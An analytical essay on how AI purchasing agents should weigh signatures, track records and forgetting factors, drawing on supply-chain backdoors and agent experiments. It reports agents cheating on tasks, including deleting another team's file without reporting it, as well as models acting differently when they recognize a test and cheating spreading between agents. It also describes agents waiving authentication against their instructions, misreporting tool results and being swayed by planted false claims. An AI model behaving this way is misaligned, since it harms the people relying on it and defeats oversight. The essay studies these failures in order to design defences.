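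Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident while looking into slow logins on a test system. He reported it publicly on March 29, 2024, which was 34 days after the release. By then, the backdoor had reached mainly test editions of Linux.

Collin states in his account of the incident that Jia Tan created and signed the altered release files, so the signatures were genuine and came from someone Collin had authorized to publish. Jia Tan also had a record of more than two years of useful work and about 11 months of releases. A user who required both a valid signature and a long record would therefore have accepted the release. A signature from an independent party that had rebuilt the files from the project's public source code might have helped, and would have been worth more than Jia Tan's, because part of the malicious code was in the signed files but not in that source.

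The other package, postmark-mcp, had a much shorter history. It was available on npm, a public library of software packages, and let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package. An impostor used Postmark's name, published 15 harmless versions, and then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server.

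Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, found that the publisher had used his real name and had a profile full of legitimate projects. The first 15 versions worked flawlessly. A buyer who counted each version as a good deal would get a beta estimate of 16/17, or 0.94, the same as for the valve supplier with 48 good ratings out of 50.

This tool turned harmful after about two days, though Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months first. Snyk, another security company, dates the first version to September 15, 2025, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the altered one to September 17. Fifteen releases in two days are much weaker evidence than 15 over two years, because users have hardly had time to discover a fault. A record should therefore show both the number of successes and the period they cover.

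Credentials would have worked better here than in the XZ Utils case. Postmark had never published such a package on npm, so anyone who required Postmark's signature would have rejected even the first version.

OSV issued a public warning, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on September 26, nine days after the altered release. The publisher deleted the package, but Koi points out that copies people had already installed went on forwarding emails. Koi guessed that about 300 organizations were affected, assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use.

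Even the discoverers couldn't be sure what kind of change they had found. Freund wrote that Jia Tan was either directly involved or the victim of a severe break-in, and thought a break-in less likely. Koi speculated that the publisher of postmark-mcp might have had money troubles or received an offer. The distinction matters because an owner whose key was stolen needs a new one, but nobody should accept a new key from an owner whochose to do harm.

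### What trust should attach to

A buyer can trust a key, a principal, a model version or a whole configuration (the model with its instructions and tools). A key is the easiest to check, but it identifies only whoever holds it. A principal lasts longer than a key and is the party a buyer can sue. The buyer can't tell from either one which software will negotiate the next deal.

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, suggests that using the company that made the model as a guide instead can go badly wrong. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

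*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released six days earlier, cheated in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September, cheated in 62.8%. A buyer that trusted an agent because it ran on "a Google model" could therefore be dealing with one that cheats in about 8% of runs or one that cheats in about 63%.

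The maker's name gives some information, since OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. But Anthropic's versions also differ, with Claude Opus 5 cheating in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The estimates are rough, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but this uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between Google's models. The tests also measure cheating on tasks rather than in trade, where the rates could be quite different.

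Knowing an agent's model version helps, but the agent's behavior also depends on its instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. The models cheated in 33.0% of attempts with the original instructions and 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more after being told not to. A supplier can therefore change its agent's behavior considerably without changing the model, but it can't assume that an instruction that improves one model's behavior will improve another's.

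This is a good reason to attach forecasts of conduct to the whole configuration. A supplier could publish a digital fingerprint of its model version, instructions and tools. The fingerprint would change whenever any of them did, but it would not reveal the instructions. It might still miss changes in outside software or services the agent relies on. Gong notes that one financial agent may rely on a language model, a data provider, a wallet operator and other agents, each of which depends on further software that someone else controls. A supplier that rents its model over the internet has to take the provider's word that the model has not changed.

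An agent's conduct can also change while its configuration stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. What an agent has recently read can therefore affect its conduct as much as its configuration does, and an auditor that tests the agent in isolation would miss this effect.

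Keeping a separate record for each configuration can also be too narrow. An agent that is updated often would have only a few deals under each one, and its reputation would restart with every update, as an unsigned program's does under SmartScreen.

An agent's authority should be tied to its key for as long as the principal endorses that key. Debts and blame should stay with the principal, even when it changes keys or models. Predictions of skill and habits should be tied to the configuration, with some evidence carried over from similar configurations. A rating could support all of these uses if it recorded the key, the principal and the configuration's fingerprint together.

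### Forgetting old evidence

A buyer that can't see a change can still give recent deals more weight. Jøsang and Ismail's beta system does this with a *forgetting factor* *λ*, a number from 0 to 1, where 1 gives old and new deals equal weight. After each deal, the buyer multiplies the old counts of good deals (*r*) and bad deals (*s*) by *λ* and then adds 1 to the count that matches the new outcome. The estimate is still (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

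Suppose a supplier completes 50 good deals, then changes and fails five times in a row. With *λ* = 0.9, the good count after 50 deals is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁴⁹ = 9.95,

which gives an estimate of 10.95/11.95, or 0.92. The five failures reduce the good count to 5.87 and bring the bad count to 4.10, so the estimate falls to 6.87/11.97, or 0.57. The table compares this with slower forgetting. Its last column shows how many failures in a row it takes before the $10,000 valve order, which needs an estimate of 0.83, is no longer worth placing.

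| Forgetting factor | After 50 good deals | After 5 more, all bad | Failures before the buyer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain beta estimate) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 1 |

If each failure costs $10,000, a buyer using the plain estimate loses $100,000 before it stops, while one using a factor of 0.9 loses $10,000.

The drawback is a short memory. With *λ* = 0.9, the total weight of all past deals can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the buyer effectively remembers about ten deals. Even after thousands of perfect deliveries, the estimate stays below 11/12, or about 0.92. The order that might stop the buyer's assembly line requires an estimate of 0.98, so the buyer could never place it.

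Ten deals are also too few to detect rare failures. Ten clean deals are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. A supplier that fails once in 100 deals has a 90% chance of completing any ten without a failure, so it usually looks the same as one that never fails. A buyer that quickly forgets old deals also gets false alarms. A supplier whose failure rate has always been 4% has a 34% chance of failing at least once in the next ten deals, and the buyer would then drop it even though nothing had changed.

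A factor of 0.98 gives a memory of about 50 deals, which is just enough to justify the more cautious order after a very long clean record. But the buyer then reacts more slowly to a real change. After such a record, the buyer stops placing the $10,000 order only after nine failures in a row, compared with one for a factor of 0.9. After 1,000 clean deals, a buyer that forgot nothing would stop only at the 200th failure.

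The factor also applies once per deal, however much time passes between deals, so an identity that has been idle for two years keeps its full estimate and can be sold with it. The buyer can account for idle time by multiplying the counts by a second factor for each month that passes.

It is better still for the buyer to discount old evidence when it has a known reason to. If a supplier announces a new model, or its fingerprint changes, the buyer can discount the record once and then let evidence accumulate in full until the next change. If the buyer keeps a fifth of the old weight, for example, the 50 good deals count as ten, the estimate drops to 0.92, and two failures are enough to bring it below 0.83. The right share to keep depends on how well the behavior of a supplier's old software predicts that of its new software, and the gap between Google's models suggests that this share may sometimes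 be close to zero.

### How long the buyer is exposed

Anyone who relies on an agent's credential is exposed from when the agent changes until they learn of the change. That period has three parts: the time until someone notices the change, the time until the issuer acts, and the time until whoever relies on the credential hears about it. The usual safeguards shorten different parts of this period.

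| Safeguard | Window left open | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Credential that expires after five minutes | Time for the issuer to find out, plus up to five minutes | Any change the issuer doesn't notice |
| Revocation | Time for the issuer to find out and act, plus the age of the last status check | Buyers that check only once |
| Test every three months | Up to three months, or about 45 days on average | An agent that behaves better when tested |
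| Test after every update | None, if the supplier waits for the result | Updates the supplier hides; a planned theft |
| Customers' ratings | Several deals, plus the delay before customers report | Harm that customers can't see |

Very short-lived credentials reduce only the last part of the delay. The public warning about postmark-mcp came nine days after the altered release. If an issuer had vouched for the publisher until then, replacing one-day credentials with five-minute ones would have shortened the exposure from at most ten days to about nine. The time needed to notice a change usually matters most, unless the owner discovers a theft immediately.

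Regular testing can reveal a change before anyone has been harmed, but the tests have to keep up with updates. Plumb (2026) reports in *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* that Gemini 3.8 Flash was Google's third Flash model in six weeks. At that pace, a supplier that always used the newest Flash model would change models six or seven times between quarterly tests.

An auditor can detect a large change in an agent's behavior with only a few tasks. Suppose the auditor gives a supplier's agent five tasks and raises an alarm if it cheats on two or more. At Neon's rate of cheating, the auditor would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the supplier had switched from Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the auditor would notice 93% of the time. A switch from Neon to Hydrogen is harder to detect, and the auditor would need about 60 tasks to have an 80% chance of noticing it with a similar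 rate of false alarms.

Ratings would reveal the switch to Flash more slowly. Suppose the models failed in deals as often as they cheated in Gray Swan's tests. A supplier using Neon might have 46 good deals and four bad ones. About eight more deals after the switch, five of them bad, would lower its plain estimate to 0.83. Customers would lose about five payments to learn something that a five-task test would probably have shown.

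A test of an agent is useful only if the agent behaves the same way in real transactions. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading models recognized that they were being evaluated and changed their behavior. A supplier that plans to steal also has no reason to fail a test, because a test offers nothing worth stealing. An auditor can make a test harder to recognize by posing as an ordinary customer, but to tempt the supplier as much as a $10,000 order would, it would have to risk $10,000.

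A buyer that runs the software itself can wait before installing an update. A two-week delay would have avoided the altered version of postmark-mcp, since the warning came on the ninth day. It would not have avoided the backdoor in XZ Utils, which went unnoticed for 34 days. Waiting also leaves known faults unrepaired, and it works only if others don't wait. Freund found the XZ backdoor because he was running a test edition of Linux that had already adopted it. A company buying valves can't delay an update to its supplier's agent, because the supplier decides when to install it.

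### Why reputations fade

Economists have asked whether a good reputation can last when the seller never changes, and found that change may help it last.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) considers a seller that may be one of two types. A committed seller always does careful work, while a strategic one does whatever pays best, which may include imitating the committed type. Buyers see only results, which depend partly on luck. The paper proves that buyers eventually recognize a strategic seller, which then loses the benefit of being mistaken for a committed one.

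The rough reason is that buyers would be slow to notice occasional carelessness. Suppose a strategic seller imitated the committed type so well that buyers always expected careful work. They would then blame a single bad result on luck and hardly change their opinion, so the seller would save money by being careless now and then. But its results would be slightly worse on average than a committed seller's, and after enough of them, buyers would eventually realize that it wasn't committed.

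This can take a long time. Suppose that 5% of batches from a careful valve maker turn out bad, compared with 10% from one that uses a cheaper alloy, and that buyers are 99% sure a supplier is careful. One bad batch halves the odds from 99:1 to 49.5:1, which leaves buyers 98% sure. If the supplier always used the cheaper alloy, it would take about 220 batches on average before buyers thought it equally likely that the supplier was careful or using the cheaper alloy. A buyer that remembered only ten deals would probably never find out. A reputation can therefore be profitable for years before it fades, and the theorem doesn't give the number of years.

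Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) shows how change can preserve the incentive to behave well. In his model, a manager's output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Employers can't observe these separately, so they estimate ability from past output and pay accordingly. The manager therefore works hard to appear able.

If ability never changes, this incentive fades as employers become sure of their estimate. Suppose ability initially varies as much as luck does, and the manager's discount factor is 0.95. Producing one extra dollar of output in the first period raises the manager's future pay by $2.15 in present value. After 50 periods, an extra dollar of output adds only $0.28, and after 500 only $0.04. But if ability drifts, employers have to keep updating their estimate. If they always give the latest result a weight of 10%, an extra dollar of output adds $0.66 however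 long the manager has worked.

The model also gives a rule for choosing a forgetting factor. A weight of 10% on the latest result means that employers multiply the weight of older results by 0.9 each time. Once the estimate has settled into a steady pattern, the best factor satisfies

(1 − *λ*)² / *λ* = (variance of the change in ability between results) / (variance of luck).

A factor of 0.9 is right if a supplier's ability typically changes from one result to the next by about a tenth as much as luck makes the results vary, and 0.98 is right if it changes by about a fiftieth as much. A buyer should therefore base the factor on its estimate of how quickly suppliers change, not on how cautious it wants to be.

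Mailath and Samuelson (2001), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, reach a similar conclusion about firms whose owners occasionally leave. Only competent firms can choose to work hard, and customers don't see when a new owner takes over the name. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that an inept owner has taken over, so customers can never be more than 98% sure that the firm is competent. If competent firms fail 5% of the time and inept ones 50%, one failure lowers customers' confidence from 98% to 83%. If owners never changed and customers had become 99.99% sure, the same failure would lower it only to 99.9%. The competent firm keeps working hard because it always has to show that an inept owner hasn't taken over.

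According to the paper, when owners leave and their names are sold, competent firms are more likely to buy an average reputation and build it up, while inept firms find it profitable to buy an excellent one and run it down. This is the same problem as with the thief who outbids an honest newcomer for a supplier's record, so customers should be most suspicious of a sale when the record is excellent.

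### Agents that are updated often

By this reasoning, frequent updates could make suppliers more careful. Customers who know that an agent may have a new model next month never trust it so much that they ignore a bad deal, so the supplier has a lasting reason to test each model before using it. Only the supplier that chooses the model has this incentive to behave well, because the model itself earns nothing from future orders.

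The argument depends on old results remaining somewhat informative after an update. If every update completely changed an agent's conduct, customers could not use its good behavior today to predict its behavior after the next update, and that good behavior would then earn the supplier nothing.

Customers can create the same problem by deleting an agent's record whenever its model changes. The manufacturer that sold one batch of valves a month stayed honest because its future profits, worth $19,000, outweighed the $9,000 it would save by not shipping. Now suppose there is a 10% chance each month of an update that clears its record. Cheating then costs it business only until the next update. The effective discount factor falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the profits at risk, $1,000 a month, are worth

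$1,000 × 0.855 / (1 − 0.855) ≈ $5,900.

The manufacturer now gains by keeping the money. It can whitewash its record by updating its agent, without changing its name.

Customers can avoid this by clearing the record of the agent's skill after an update while keeping the record of what its principal owes. If the old model often confused two valve sizes, that matters little once the supplier has replaced it, but an undelivered batch should still count against the company. A dishonest supplier will blame the old model for the missing batch too, and a customer may be unable to disprove it. The customer doesn't need to settle the question if it clears such a loss from the record only after the supplier has repaid it. An honest supplier can then recover from a faulty model, and a dishonest one can't clear its record without returning what it stole.

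## How well do AI agents judge credentials and track records?

A rule about which losses to forgive, or which auditors to believe, helps only if the purchasing agent applies it sensibly. An agent that runs on a language model can do this only as well as the model weighs evidence. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that capable models respond fairly well to a partner's record when they can see the results themselves. They do much worse with claims they can't check, and a valid signature on a false claim barely helps them.

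### Paying to check a teammate

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust by how much agents spend on checking one another. Four agents, A to D, play a series of games in which they escape from a room if one of them submits the correct four-part password. Each agent gets one puzzle, whose answer is one part of the password. For the other parts, it can see which agents endorse an answer but not the answer itself.

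In each round an agent can pass, submit a password, or pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it itself. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, one agent dies at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

A, B and C ran on the model under test. D followed a script, so Chen could choose the games in which D would answer wrongly. The others never saw D's mistakes directly and had to infer them from conflicting endorsements or from a teammate's death.

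Some models check more than others by default, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless copy, which reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier games. A model that checks less than its memoryless copy is presumably relying on its teammates' record. The table gives the average number of checks per game and the average score in coins.

| Model | Checks: no memory | Checks: D always right | Checks: D wrong in game 1 | Coins: D always right | Coins: D wrong in games 1 and 2 |
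|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.39 | 2.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.08 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.80 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.79 | 1.92 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.44 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The four larger models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when their partner was reliable. GPT-5.4 mini cut it less, and Chen's table and appendix are inconsistent on whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how much it checked.

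Checking rose again when D failed after a good start. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.5 checks in the games where D was right, compared with 1.3 when D never failed. Sonnet averaged 2.9, compared with 2.2.

Models also differed in which teammates they checked. After D failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed 28%, up from 3%. Opus and Sonnet still directed about a quarter of their checks at D, so they checked it about as often as teammates that had done nothing wrong.

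Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score in every scenario. When D sometimes failed, only 44% of its agents survived, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of the deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password. Chen concludes that compulsory checking is not a safety policy when delay is harmful. That seems right for this game, but Flash is an older and smaller model, and whatever made it indecisive may also have kept it from learning to trust D. The game's penalty for delay is also harsh, whereas a pump company that takes another day to check a supplier usually loses very little.

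The samples were small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures, so differences between models are only suggestive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, and these numbers may not apply to them.

### Comparison with a Bayesian counter

Chen found that models regained trust more slowly than they formed it, and likens this to the human tendency to give bad impressions more weight than good ones. But an unbiased counter of evidence would do the same. Suppose an agent still has its four coins, is about to submit a password, and doubts only D's part. If it trusts D, it keeps four coins with probability *p*, the chance that D is right. If it checks, it keeps three for certain. It should therefore trust D when

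4*p* > 3,

that is, when *p* is above 0.75. The beta estimate reaches 0.75 after two correct games if D has never failed, after five if D failed once at the start, and after eight if it failed twice. This leaves out what the teammates might do, but it shows that slow recovery need not be a bias. By the same standard, Flash was plainly wrong to go on checking as it did.

The models differed more clearly from a counter in how they responded to the timing of failures. Chen compared failures in games 1 and 2 with failures in games 1 and 5. From the sixth game on, a beta counter gives identical estimates in both cases, because the number of failures is the same. A counter with a forgetting factor of 0.9 would give D a slightly lower trust estimate at the end of the eleven games after the spread failures (0.79 against 0.80), because one of them was more recent. Sonnet did the opposite, aiming 57%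 of its checks at D after the adjacent failures and 24% after the spread ones. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%.

Chen suggests that the models remember a partner's history as a short story, and that two failures in a row make a more convincing story about an unreliable partner. The models may also have missed one of the spread failures, since D's mistakes were hidden. Sonnet's 24% is about the same as its rate after a single failure. The pattern is less clear when the adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5. Opus then aimed only 27% of its checks at D, although that average includes the three good games beforehand.

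Other experiments find that models update their beliefs in a way that is close to Bayesian, with lapses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models get worse at updating over long interactions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) finds that they discount weak later evidence when it contradicts a strong early signal, even if the prompt tells them to update by Bayes' rule. A purchasing agent with this habit could keep trusting a supplier whose deliveries were slowly getting worse. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) defends treating model agents as approximately Bayesian when they deal with each other repeatedly in a stable environment, but the environment is not stable if a supplier changes its software.

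### Ignoring what the seller gains

GPT-5.1 scored best in Chen's game but did badly as a customer in Erlei and Meub (2026), *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*. In its simulated markets, four sellers compete for four customers. Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be small or big, and only the sellers can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both kinds. The customer gains 10 if the treatment works but has to pay even if it doesn't.

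Suppose customers can see which treatment they receive. One seller charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, so it earns 1 either way and has no reason to lie. Another charges 3 and 6, which looks cheaper, but it earns nothing on the expensive treatment. If it cares only about profit, it will sell everyone the cheap one. A customer can expect to gain 5 on average from the first seller and only 2 from the second.

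Erlei and Meub report that the GPT-5.1 customers looked at how high prices were and ignored these incentives. Over 16 rounds, most of them learned to buy, but sellers not instructed to care about others kept cheating. Letting customers recognize sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects on honesty. Buying was still reasonable, since a low enough price makes even a dishonest seller better than no treatment. But the customers' choices gave sellers little reason to become honest, so reputation did little to deter bad behavior, which is one of its main purposes.

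### Awards that nobody has checked

A supplier can also write "certified" in its description without presenting any credential. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) tested how shopping agents react to such claims. In this Microsoft simulation, customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for an order. In one version, some businesses' descriptions listed invented honors, such as a Michelin Guide feature and a James Beard Award nomination. In another, they falsely claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and a top rating. The customers' agents could not verify these claims.

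Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected when a manipulative business claimed awards or popularity. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, and the business typically received less than one of three possible payments. The smaller open models GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid it more often when it made these claims. Each result is an average of five runs. No business in the test had a genuine award, so an agent that ignored all awards would have done as well as one that could tell real awards from fake ones.

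Another result casts doubt on whether the agents weighed evidence at all. When several businesses made offers, every model chose the first to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, so a supplier would gain more from replying quickly than from an honest audit.

More specific lies seem to persuade agents better than awards do. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, a July 2026 paper on marketplace agents, showed four models two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features added. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the false listing at least 95% of the time. A buyer with no reason to suspect a lie can reasonably choose the listing with more features, so someone has to check that the features are real.

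*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft, tested newer models in nine simulated online stores where all the information was true. Each task had one best product, and in some conditions the store promoted others. Without promotion, GPT-5.6 Sol on its low reasoning setting bought the best product in all 60 attempts. It did so in 58 attempts when the store gave other products badges and displayed their ratings more prominently, in 59 when the store used popularity and scarcity cues, and in 38 when the store placed sponsored products near the top of the results.

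So badges had little effect on this model, and the loss of one or two purchases in 60 could be chance. Its main weakness was stopping its search too soon. In a harder version with 2,112 products, the same model at high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of attempts without promotion. With promotion, it failed to buy the best product in all 50 attempts, each time stopping on the first of 88 pages of results.

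Smaller current models still fall for plain fraud. *ScamWorld* (2026) found that six of them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, were deceived at rates between 24% and 47% by websites offering goods that the seller could not or would not deliver.

Even an agent that recognizes a false claim may be influenced by it. In one example from *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 identified a planted source as probably fabricated, explained which listing it was meant to promote, and wrote that it would disregard the source. The listing still rose from fifth place to second. A single ranking can change for other reasons, but a model's claim that it ignored a source isn't proof that it did.

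### Signatures that a program has checked

A verified signature rules out forgery, but a model may read more into it. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, asked agents to choose between two software packages. The publisher of the worse package had added a false claim about the other, such as that its developers had stopped working on it. This is like a valve supplier writing in its signed offer that its competitor has closed.

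The false sentence succeeded in all 72 cases without a signature. With a valid signature from the publisher, it succeeded in 69, and in half of the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim, although the signature showed only who had published the package.

Louck and colleagues also tried the unsigned version on 13 other models, where it succeeded in 51% of 840 decisions. It never worked on GPT-5.5 in 24 cases, but it worked on Claude Opus 5 in 10 of 24, more often than on several smaller models. A buyer can't assume that a recent, capable model is safe.

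When the researchers rewrote each description as a quotation from its publisher, so that the model could tell who was speaking, all 72 attacks still worked. Adding a warning that nobody had checked such statements reduced the number of successful attacks to 51, and deleting the false sentence reduced it to zero.

They propose checking whether the speaker is entitled to make the claim. A publisher may describe its own package but may not declare a rival's abandoned, unless the platform has given it authority over that kind of statement. A program can look up this entitlement from who is speaking and about whom, without determining whether the claim is true. The rule does not block false claims that a supplier makes about itself, such as an invented award.

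Models also make mistakes when they run the checking procedure. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) built agents that exchanged credentials before talking. Ordinary software made and verified the signatures, but OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, decided what to send and what to do next. Some dropped a field or misspelled an attribute while passing a credential on, so the signature no longer matched. Others forgot data they already had or waited forever for a message.

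Most of these errors were safe, because a damaged credential fails the check and the deal stops. But in one of more than 800 runs, an agent failed to authenticate itself, and the two agents agreed, against their instructions, that checking only one side was good enough. An attacker could make far more attempts than that and argue for the exception each time.

### What to leave to the model

Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to move credential handling into ordinary code and leave the model to start conversations, decide what to disclose, and interpret claims. The same division would suit the valve order. Code should verify the signatures, expiry dates and spending limits, and the model should not be able to waive a failed check. Code should also count deliveries, apply the forgetting factor, and compare the estimate with the 0.83 that the order requires. These steps have right answers,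 and a program's result doesn't depend on how the supplier words its offer.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) uses a similar split in one of its tests. A program calculates the probability of each state two partners might be in and adds the figures to the prompt, without recommending an action. The model only has to make the decision, so researchers can separate errors in calculating the probabilities from bad choices.

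The buyer also needs evidence that the checks took place. *PCM* (2026) proposes a message format for agents to address the fact that language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred. The format routes an agent's tool calls through a signing service that the agent can't control, and attaches the log entries to the agent's messages. If the purchasing agent reports that it verified a certificate, the pump company can check the log instead of relying on the agent's report.

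Code can also make an agent search more thoroughly. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write down the user's requirements before browsing, and gave it a tool for testing whether its search was complete. In the store with 2,112 products, its success rate rose from zero to 80%. With similar advice in the prompt instead, the rate was only 13%. For the valves, a program could block any order until it had collected a set number of offers or a deadline had passed, which would remove the advantage of replying first.

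The model is still needed for questions that no simple rule can answer. It can judge whether 50 deals in garden hoses are good evidence of how a supplier will handle industrial valves, whether an audit covered the right factory, or whether a customer's complaint is about a late delivery or a missing one. Its answers go into the count, and they can be wrong. When Louck and colleagues had two models look for claims about rivals in 600 ordinary pairs of listings, one flagged six and the other four, but both flagged only two of the same ones. If the purchasing agent's model misread six of the rated supplier's 48 good reviews as bad, the estimate would fall from 0.94 to just below 0.83 and the program would refuse a sound order. The company should have a person reread a sample of the reviews, especially when misreading a few would change the decision.
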